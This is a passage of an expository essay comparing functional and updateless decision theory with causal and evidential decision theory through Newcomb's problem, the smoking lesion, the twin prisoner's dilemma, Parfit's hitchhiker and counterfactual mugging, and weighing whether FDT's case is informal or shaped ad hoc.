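# Functional and updateless decision theory: informal argument, formal proof and the charge of ad hoc adjustment

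## What do the rival decision theories say, and what is the dispute about method?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. Most work in the field starts from expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (its value to her) by its probability and adds the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $500 has an expected value of $50, so someone who values every dollar equally should prefer it to a sure $40.

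The probabilities in that sum vary with the option, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of connection between option and outcome should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one camp requires the connection to be causal, while the other requires only that the choice be evidence for the outcome. In most everyday decisions the difference doesn't matter, because the only things that correlate with a choice are its effects. It matters when something correlates with the choice without being its effect, for example when someone has predicted the choice, a second agent reasons in just the same way, or a hidden condition produces both the choice and some harm. Philosophers call such cases Newcomblike problems, after Newcomb's problem, the most famous of them. Functional and updateless decision theory are two fairly recent proposals for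 dealing with them.

### The four theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent holds fixed everything her act cannot influence, including the past, and considers what each act would cause.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. She evaluates each act by supposing she has learned that she performed it, revising her beliefs to fit, and judging how good she would then expect things to be.

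*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference between evidential and causal decision theory with an agent who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. An evidential decision theorist reasons from the news that she took the $1, which may lead us to suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. A causal decision theorist reasons from what would have happened if she had taken the $1, which is that she would have ended up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

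Functional decision theory (FDT) says that an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would yield the best outcome. A decision function is a fixed rule that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. FDT evaluates the function instead of the act because one function can run in several places at once. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the behaviour of both systems depends on the same function. If a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, then it has already run something very like her function. An FDT agent who imagines choosing differently will therefore imagine the prediction changing too, but not things that merely correlate with her choice.

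Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy that is best by one's prior, without first conditioning on what one has observed. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation, and a prior is what one believed before observing anything. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes an agent who rates every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, she looks up the output that the mapping assigns to it.

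A puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Dai (2009) used as a first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, shows the effect clearly. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent who has seen heads and revised her beliefs accordingly sees only a loss of $100 in paying. An agent who rates whole plans by what she believed before the toss sees an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, an average gain of $4,950, so she pays. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse when asked, though LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where UDT began, notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

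FDT and UDT belong to a family called logical decision theories. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished draft that argues for the family, states the shared principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." It adds that this statement is informal and that no member of the family is clearly ahead of the rest. FDT and UDT differ only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of FDT that picks acts, because it is easier to explain, but they say in a footnote that they prefer one that picks policies. Arbital uses the policy version of FDT and calls it updateless for that reason.

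### The four dilemmas

This debate relies mainly on four dilemmas. The payoffs below come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who use dollars to represent utility.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take two boxes, A and B ("two-boxing"), or only box B ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a 99% record has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. A CDT agent reasons that her choice can't change what is in box B, and that two-boxing gets her an extra $1,000 whether it is full or empty. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about what is in box B. The million is 99% likely to be there if she one-boxes and 1% likely if she two-boxes, so she values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. An FDT agent gets the same two figures by asking what would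 follow if her decision function returned one answer or the other, taking into account that the predictor's model of her would return the same answer.

The smoking lesion problem counts against EDT. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does her no harm. An EDT agent refrains, because learning that she is a smoker would be terrible news. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her and computes nothing about her decision, so she has no reason to imagine it disappearing when she imagines abstaining.

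The smoking lesion is a troublesome example, as all sides recognize. Readers find it hard to forget that smoking does cause cancer, so Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replaced it with chewing gum. In his version, a gene called CGTA makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Chewing gum protects both groups, but it is also evidence that one carries the gene. Arbital's version uses a parasite that makes infected people fond of cats. A deeper difficulty remains however the story is told. If everyone in the population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot correlate with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point, call the problem "badly confused", and say they keep it only for its historical significance.

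In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her perfect psychological twin are in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will cooperate too. An FDT agent cooperates because the same course of reasoning produces both choices, and she prefers the outcome in which it leads both to cooperate.

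In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver pulls up. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. No one can enforce the promise, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because she has nothing further to gain. She knows in the desert that she will refuse, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without her. An FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgement depended on what her decision function would return in the city.

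| Dilemma | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Psychological twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, on arrival | Refuse | Refuse, if she knows that she is in the city | Pay | Pay |

In the EDT column, the hitchhiker verdict depends on what the agent already knows. An agent who knows that she has reached the city cannot learn from her own refusal that she is still in the desert. As Arbital describes it, she would conclude that the driver had misread her face. By paying, she would learn only that she is $1,000 poorer, so EDT favours refusing. Suppose instead that she had to decide before she knew whether the driver would take her. If the driver is 99% accurate about honest and dishonest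 promises alike, someone who will pay expects to lose $10,990 on average, and someone who will refuse expects to lose $990,000, so EDT favours paying.

There are exceptions in the other rows too. An EDT agent who is already certain that she will two-box does not one-box, because she cannot condition on an act to which she assigns zero probability. Some defenders of EDT have versions in which the agent smokes in the lesion case. One relies on the "tickle defence", roughly the idea that an agent who has noticed her own craving learns nothing more about her arteries from giving in to it. Another relies on ratification, a procedure that tests an act on the supposition that one has finally decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in both versions the agent also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

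The UDT column is less well supported than it looks, because Dai's original post works through none of the four dilemmas. The entries are inferred from Arbital's verdicts for the whole family and from Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that choosing policies instead of acts makes no difference in the cases they treat.

### From Gibbard and Harper to functional decision theory

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an example built to set the principle of dominance (take the act that leaves you better off however things stand) against another standard principle of choice. Nozick favoured taking both boxes. Lesion-type cases also have a dominant act, and nearly everyone is willing to take it. Nozick asked his opponents what difference between the cases makes it right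 to follow dominance there but not in Newcomb's problem, a question Yudkowsky quotes at length in the 2010 paper.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978, reprinted 1981) held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a lesion-type case about King Solomon. As Yudkowsky and Soares report the argument, a consistent agent must therefore either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. Gibbard and Harper started from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They then developed a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter, and gave CDT one of its standard formulations.

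Many people still wanted to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and some tried to combine the two theories. Arbital mentions a proposal of Nozick's to average causal and evidential expected utility, so that a large evidential gain could outweigh a small causal loss. This works in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 on the evidential calculation and behind by $1,000 on the causal one. But Yudkowsky and Soares show that renaming the parts of their evidential model of Newcomb's problem turns it into a model of the smoking lesion. The numbers stay the same, so an average with fixed weights that favours one-boxing also favours not smoking. Getting both verdicts would require changing the weights from case to case.

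The logical decision theories came out of online discussion. According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai published the first version of UDT, not yet under that name, in a post on 13 August 2009. Dai explained that Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own "timeless decision theory" (TDT) any time soon, so Dai had tried to put together an alternative from ideas in circulation. He asked readers to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm and consider what would follow logically if that algorithm returned one output instead of another. He left open how an agent could know what follows logically, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to do it. This first version chose an output for the particular input received. In February 2010, Dai changed it to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and McAllister describes this later version.

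Yudkowsky responded within a week. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized TDT in one sentence: choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation you implement, including the output of every other instance and simulation of it. He estimated that the theory would solve 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature, and acknowledged that Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have solved one of the rest. According to the long paper on TDT that followed in 2010, the theory would give the one-box answer in Newcomb's problem, the causal answer in lesion-type cases and mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, "for reasons similar to human intuition". In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein then identified two promising ideas from this line of work: choosing policies, and reasoning about what would be the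 case if a logical fact were different. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares published the case for FDT in a paper written for academic philosophers.

### The two claims in dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares claim as their contribution "a single simple decision rule" that does better than both CDT and EDT in a principled and routine way. They acknowledge that an agent could already outperform both by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, which they say has been known since Gibbard and Harper. The success of their paper therefore depends on its method at least as much as on its verdicts, and two statements about method in its conclusion deserve close reading.

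One dispute about method concerns the kind of support Yudkowsky and Soares give for functional decision theory (FDT). They call it "an informal case for FDT's superiority", and they build it from a few familiar dilemmas. They would prefer to have a general measure for comparing theories and a formal criterion for telling fair problems from unfair ones, but they had neither. A fair problem is roughly one whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on which theory she uses to decide. They add that they do not yet know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories, or even how to define optimality formally. Yet the paper also makes much bolder claims, such as that FDT works where CDT and EDT fail. Its equations and worked calculations show precisely what an FDT agent does in a dilemma, given a model of it. The step from "FDT agents do well in these dilemmas" to "FDT is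 the better theory" remains informal, and it also depends on how one scores the dilemmas. Schwarz, in his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes the paper's driving intuition to be that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. A reader who rejects that standard can accept every calculation without accepting that FDT is the better theory.

In the other statement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT succeeds without "any ad-hoc emendations to the theory" to accommodate certain classes of dilemmas. They add that it needs neither "complicated ratification procedures", like those that Richard Jeffrey, Ellery Eells and James Joyce proposed for the older theories, nor "costly precommitment mechanisms", by which an agent binds her later choice in advance, since FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act. The paper's overview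 has a slightly different version, in which FDT requires no ad hoc adjustments "for each new decision problem one faces". That version is about an agent who applies a finished theory, while the one in the conclusion is about the theorists who built it. A theory could meet the overview's standard but not the conclusion's if its builders had shaped it around the dilemmas on which it now does well.

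A remark Yudkowsky made when TDT was still largely unpublished gives some support to that worry. He wrote in reply to a critic that plenty of people had called for a decision theory that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case, and that the question was how to produce one that seemed "reasonably formal". Many had also recommended precommitment, he added, but it had its own problems. So the desired verdicts were chosen first, and then a rule was sought that would produce them. This does not count against the rule, since theorists in many fields start from the results they hope to recover, and a compact rule that recovers all of them has some value. But the rule's agreement with the original verdicts is weaker evidence for it than it would be if the rule had come first and the verdicts had been a surprise.

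The first question is how much of the case for FDT and UDT has been proved, and how much rests on informal argument from a handful of dilemmas. The second is whether the single rule spares its followers the repairs that other theories make through precommitment and ratification, or whether its designers built those repairs into the rule when they decided what it should say.

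## Which informal arguments support functional and updateless decision theory?

Most of the case for FDT and UDT rests on six informal arguments. Some count only against causal decision theory, others only against evidential decision theory, and one serves mainly to discredit an intuition that conflicts with FDT. Each argument has a premise that an opponent can reject without contradiction.

### Twins and calculators

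The two calculators that show the same sum on opposite sides of the world illustrate subjunctive dependence, but the comparison also works as an argument:

1. Two systems that compute the same function on the same input will give the same output, even if neither affects the other.
2. An agent's twin, or a predictor with an accurate model of her, computes the function that she is now computing.
3. When an agent imagines choosing differently, she should also imagine a change in everything that depends on that function.

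An agent who accepts all three will imagine her twin's choice, or the prediction, changing along with her own.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish subjunctive dependence from correlation and causation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours merely correlate, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the Tokyo one pink. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows depends on it in both ways. They also argue that calculators could agree without a shared history of human design, because humans and aliens on different sides of the universe might have discovered arithmetic independently.

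A causal theorist can grant the first two premises and reject the third. She agrees that her twin will do whatever she does, but nothing she does affects the other room, so she sees no reason to imagine the twin's choice changing when she weighs her own. Similarly, someone who reads the Paris display learns what the Tokyo display shows without affecting it.

An evidential theorist objects for a different reason: she already cooperates with her twin without needing a new kind of dependence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops this objection through a framework for agents that are part of the world they predict. These agents condition on their own actions, as EDT recommends, and link their beliefs about their own policy to their beliefs about other agents that work in similar ways. The framework is supposed to capture some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals,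 which are suppositions that a logical fact is different from what it is. If it succeeds, the calculators are a reason to pay attention to similar agents, but not to prefer FDT to EDT.

The analogy is also clearest when the predictor runs a perfect model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence without removing it, much as a cosmic ray might upset one calculator. The analogy is less clear for a predictor who goes by someone's reputation or manner. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, insists on testing theories against problems that could actually arise. It argues that if FDT takes both boxes in a realistic Newcomb problem, FDT loses one of its main attractions, since the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer would apply to it too.

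### Two bindings

Yudkowsky devised a test to show that Newcomb's problem and lesion-type cases differ in structure, contrary to what Gibbard and Harper held. Before the prediction, a CDT agent gets the chance to commit herself irrevocably to taking one box. She accepts, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill box B. She then gets the chance to commit herself to avoiding chewing gum, in the version with the abscess gene. She refuses, because avoiding gum won't change her genes and gum protects her throat. The 2017 paper applies the same test to smoking.

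The argument also needs the premise that if an agent would accept different bindings in two dilemmas, the dilemmas differ in a way that matters for choice. Given that premise, one can consistently take one box and smoke.

A causal theorist agrees about both bindings but rejects this premise. She thinks CDT already explains why the agent accepts one and refuses the other, because an early binding causes the prediction but binding never causes the gene. Once the predictor has left, the agent would also refuse to bind herself to taking one box. The test therefore shows a difference between the two bindings, but not between the two later choices. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz adds that someone who has bound herself makes no decision when she reaches the boxes. She carries out her plan blindly, so a rational agent might end up with one box without having rationally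 chosen it at that point.

Yudkowsky's puzzle of Newcomb's Soda can show whether the test depends on the gene already being in place when the agent considers the binding, because here the agent can consider it before drinking the soda. Participants in a trial will drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the soda that produces the desire for chocolate receives $1,000,000 afterwards, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

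A CDT agent chooses vanilla, and would also commit to vanilla before drinking the soda. An EDT agent choosing after she drinks prefers chocolate, which she values at $900,000 against $101,000 for vanilla. Before drinking, however, she would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. At that point she values vanilla at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000. She therefore wants to prevent her own later choice, even though the payoff depends only on the soda and the flavour, not on when she decides.

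Yudkowsky accuses EDT and CDT of the same fault. An EDT agent may object that her decision carries different news before and after the soda, and a CDT agent may object that hers has different effects before and after the prediction. Both objections fail if the equivalence of two decisions depends only on the agent's outcome. Defenders of either theory can reject that assumption, and Yudkowsky concedes at this stage that he hasn't yet made the case for it.

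Yudkowsky also tried the two puzzles on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and settled on vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. The fourth took two boxes and chose vanilla. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the sample is small. These answers show that some people combine one-boxing with the causal answer to a lesion-type case, but not that they are right to do so.

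### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people consider FDT's answer wrong.

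Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing the transparent Newcomb problem with Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver gives help worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay her $1,000 once safe. The predictor gives $1,000,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after seeing the money. They argue that problems with the same structure deserve the same answer, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people answer differently because of how the problems are presented. One story makes people picture cash left on a table, and the other makes them picture death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that shift so easily.

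This comparison is no objection to a causal or evidential theorist who treats the cases alike by refusing to pay and taking both boxes. If the two intuitions conflict, we must give up at least one, but the comparison doesn't show which. A two-boxer can say that the desert and the debt of gratitude distort our judgement of the hitchhiker case, and that Newcomb's problem raises the same question without those distractions.

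She can also doubt that the structures match for ordinary people. Schwarz, replying to a reader, points out that real people care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing as well as money. Someone who cares about keeping her word loses something by cheating the driver that she doesn't lose by taking a visible $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can stipulate that the dollar figures include everything the agent values, but then the reader has to set aside the concerns that made paying seem right.

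The intuition about transparent boxes isn't uniform either. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class used EDT's reasoning. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing in the transparent version, because they were impressed by the benefit of being committed to taking one box.

### The value of information

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares use this principle against EDT. Suppose that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes can put on a blindfold. If she looks, she'll take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen it. If she can't look, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and takes one box. With a predictor who is 99% accurate in both situations, she expects $11,000 if she looks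 and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind either way, so she gains nothing by wearing one.

An evidential theorist can reply that the economists' principle has exceptions. In 1967 I. J. Good gave a now-famous proof that an informed decision is never worse in expectation than an uninformed one, and Schwarz discusses counterexamples to it in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*. The transparent boxes are a natural candidate for an exception, because the predictor rewards people for how they would respond to what they see. Looking is usually harmless, but here it changes which test the agent faces.

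The blindfold is not a problem for causal theorists, because a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without it. Causal theorists also have their own argument from information, which Schwarz describes in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. In his example, an imaginary friend has looked inside the opaque box of the ordinary problem. You know that if you had your friend's information, whatever it was, you would rationally prefer to take both boxes, and the argument concludes that you should therefore take both now. An FDT agent has to deny that she would prefer both boxes if she knew what the friend knows. She gives the same answer in the transparent problem, so a two-boxer who rejects it there will find the argument from the friend convincing.

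### Should a theory endorse its own use?

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem next week is in this position. If she rewrites her algorithm now to take one box, she causes a reliable predictor to fill box B, which otherwise stays empty. By CDT's own calculation, the rewrite is worth about $1,000,000 and the existing algorithm about $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT recommends this change only for future dilemmas, not for Newcomblike problems already under way. They argue that CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice, because the correct theory would endorse its own use.

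Yudkowsky recognizes that the demand for reflective consistency is too strong in its simplest form. A superintelligence might threaten to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. Any sensible theory would then advise the agent to adopt the alphabetical rule, but that doesn't make it a good rule. Yudkowsky therefore limits the demand to problems in which the payoff depends on the agent's decision and not on the algorithm that produced it. He also says he has never seen a formal framework for calculating the expected utility of entire decision algorithms. Without one, we can test for reflective inconsistency only in particular problems.

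According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT fails the demand and deny that this matters. On their view a rational agent may have good reason to turn herself into someone who will later choose irrationally. They reject the premise that if a disposition is worth having, the acts that express it are rational. (Whether an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act is a large question in its own right.)

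Schwarz disputes the claim that one-boxing is the better disposition to have. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she has predicted that you would take *two* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge case, and FDT agrees. But people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think we are more likely to meet the demon in the original problem than the one in the Revenge case. A reader replied that people constantly decide whom to trust by predicting how others will behave, while vengeful demons are rare. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the value of a one-boxing disposition depend on which problems are common, which is an empirical question.

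### Counterfactual mugging

The arguments so far apply to FDT and UDT alike. Counterfactual mugging shows why someone would go further and decide without updating on what she has observed. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), the predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads, the reverse of the version described earlier. The agent learns about the game only after the coin has landed tails. She will never meet the predictor again, and handing over the money has no further effect.

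Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Nesov admits that paying after the coin lands tails "seems absurd", and ends by asking readers whether paying is really an example of winning.

The argument for paying assumes that learning how the coin fell gives the agent no reason to abandon the plan that was best beforehand. Followers of CDT and EDT reject this because they have learned that the coin fell tails, so they cannot win the $10,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes timeless decision theory's answer as seemingly undefined. Even CDT seems to favour paying if the predictor keeps coming back, but only because paying now improves the agent's prospects in the next round.

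Critics of UDT can call the argument circular, because the average of $4,950 gives half its weight to heads, and the dispute is about whether heads should still count for someone who has seen tails. Defenders answer that we are considering the problem before any coin has fallen, and can see that paying is the better plan. That is a good reason to make a plan now, but less obviously a reason for the agent to pay, because Nesov describes an agent who never made one.

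A symmetrical version of the puzzle avoids the appeal to averages. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays either way is certain to gain $9,900, while one who refuses either way is certain to get nothing. UDT's advantage no longer depends on giving weight to a world that the agent knows isn't hers. But an evidential theorist might pay here too, because paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. That evidence may be weaker if the two requests differ, for example if the predictor asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails.

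AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* offers a more philosophical defence, tracing UDT to several beliefs: that there is no objective present moment, that no self persists through time, that a person is no different in principle from an automaton that functions identically, and that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. If you accept all this, a predictor's simulation of you is another instance of you facing the same choice, and paying the mugger helps another branch. This defence gives reasons for paying rather than only asserting that you should, but it depends on strong metaphysical claims. Nesov's version of the mugging also blocks the appeal to parallel universes, because he stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost all of them.

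Even someone who accepts the updateless approach has to decide how likely each situation is. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the first. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first is below about 33%. In the original puzzle, paying is best because of the prior that is given.

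### An argument for readers who prefer updating

Some philosophers think that UDT doesn't really disagree with CDT and EDT, because UDT is a theory of which policy is best, while CDT and EDT are theories of which act is best. To persuade them, defenders of UDT have to show that decision theory should evaluate policies rather than acts.

One informal argument treats a decision problem as the entire set-up into which we could place any method of choosing, including every occasion on which a predictor works out what the method would do. The usual description covers only a decision-point, meaning an agent's beliefs and the acts open to her at one moment. With the broader definition, we can ask whether a particular method fits the problem as described. The smoking lesion fits causal decision theory (CDT) badly. If all CDT agents smoke and know it, a CDT agent can't believe that smoking distinguishes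 the sick from the healthy among people like her. Any method fits the transparent-box problem, because the predictor can always work out what the method would do on seeing two full boxes. When we compare methods by their average results over a whole problem, the best ones leave the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem and pay the mugger in counterfactual mugging.

This argument gives a reason to care about policies without starting from an intuition about any one case. But UDT needs a prior from somewhere, while CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs (CDT also needs causal information). The result also depends on what counts as describing the problem to the agent correctly. If she must always know that she might exist only in the predictor's imagination, an agent who updates can take that possibility into account, and much of UDT's advantage may disappear.

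A related argument starts from what makes something a single agent. Its decisions normally serve a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another, and someone who refuses to pay the mugger on tails deprives her heads self of $10,000. But she may care only about how things go in the actual world, whichever that turns out to be. Her tails self and heads self then want different things, so refusing doesn't work against a shared purpose. Even on this argument, the case for UDT depends on what the agent cares about.

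### Can a verdict support a theory?

People discussing these puzzles often start out sure that they should smoke in the lesion case, or cooperate with their twin, and then look for a theory that agrees. A serious objection to this method is that judging that I should cooperate means judging that the reasons for cooperating are decisive, and this judgement isn't a further reason to cooperate. Any justification it has comes from the reasons behind it, so a theory should be tested against those reasons rather than against the judgement.

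Intuitions about verdicts are still useful on this view, because they help us find reasons. If I feel sure that I should cooperate with my twin, I can ask why. Perhaps it's because my cooperating is good evidence about what she will do, which is a reason to cooperate under EDT. Or perhaps it's because I am, in the relevant sense, the algorithm that both of us are running, so that I settle both choices, which favours FDT. My conviction fits both explanations equally well, so it gives me no grounds for choosing between them. If I decide that I am an algorithm *because* I want to cooperate and also want to smoke, I have derived a view about what I am from a view about what I should do, when I ought to do the reverse.

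A strong intuition might be a sign of good reasons that someone can't yet put into words. A chess master's hunches deserve this kind of trust because she has played thousands of games and seen how they ended. Newcomblike problems provide no such feedback. A one-boxer who finds the million learns that the predictor foresaw her choice, which two-boxers never doubted, but she doesn't learn whether the choice was rational.

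The main reply comes from reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, without giving either automatic priority. A principle that seems obvious in the abstract may lose its appeal when we see what it implies, and it would be odd to ignore that. Someone who had never thought about a case like the smoking lesion might not be sure that we shouldn't "manage the news". *When to take one box, when to take two* sets a similar standard by requiring a theory to agree with the intuitions that survive examination of a problem and related problems.

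Someone who objects to relying on verdicts can accept much of this. She can let cases prompt her to re-examine a principle, and she can let reasons support one another. But she denies that the bare verdict adds support once she has examined the reasons behind it. I think the objection is right, at least in this dispute, because people disagree about the verdicts that would decide between the theories. Reflective equilibrium lets each side keep the view it started with. *When to take one box, when to take two* uses considered intuitions to arrive at CDT, while Yudkowsky uses his to arrive at a theory that takes one box.

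### Where the six arguments start

| Argument | Starts from | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Twins and calculators | A reason | Systems that compute the same function give matching outputs |
| Two bindings | Verdicts | A CDT agent accepts one binding and refuses the other |
| Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker | Verdicts | Many people pay the driver but take both boxes |
| Value of information | A reason | A rational agent never expects information to hurt her |
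| Self-endorsement | A reason | A correct theory recommends its own use |
| Counterfactual mugging | A reason | Paying is the best plan before the toss |

The two bindings show how a verdict can be useful. Both sides agree about which one a CDT agent would accept, and the explanation is a real difference between the cases, since a predictor responds to what the agent is disposed to do and a lesion doesn't. Comparing Newcomb's problem with Parfit's hitchhiker achieves less, because the comparison can only cast doubt on a verdict. In counterfactual mugging, unusually, the common verdict goes against UDT, so nobody can accuse UDT's defenders of starting from the popular answer.

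AlephNeil's treatment of the smoking lesion is more open to that accusation. UDT assumes that the agent controls her own source code, but the lesion is supposed to have already determined part of it. AlephNeil has UDT set aside the lesion's influence and ignore the correlation between lesion and choice, so it recommends smoking. One otherwise admiring reader said that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

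Starting from reasons doesn't settle the matter in FDT's favour, because CDT has reasons too. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz gives a principle he calls Could-Have-Done-Better, which forbids choosing an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. An agent who takes a visible million but leaves the $1,000 beside it violates this principle. *When to take one box, when to take two* likewise finds its primary support for CDT in our intuitions about how causality works rather than in the verdicts themselves.

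The arguments from self-endorsement and the value of information are also not fully independent of the argument that FDT agents get more utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this further argument gives the arguments from precommitment and information "their teeth". They add that they would plausibly endorse binding or blindfolding oneself if these practices really did bring more utility.

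## Is earning more utility a neutral test between theories?

According to the argument from utility, any predictor who can follow the reasoning behind each theory will see that CDT and EDT agents take both transparent boxes and that FDT agents leave the $1,000. As a result, FDT agents almost always find box B full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that defenders of all three theories would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They say that if some other theory were correct, loving parents would have to hide the textbooks from their children.

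Nobody disputes that one-boxers go home richer on average. The dispute is over whether going home richer shows that someone chose well.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, answered for two-boxers in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?". The title is the taunt that one-boxers aim at people who think themselves rational and leave with $1,000. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. It was already missing when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people she expected to choose irrationally. Two-boxers took all the money available to them, while one-boxers had $1,001,000 in front of them and left $1,000 behind.

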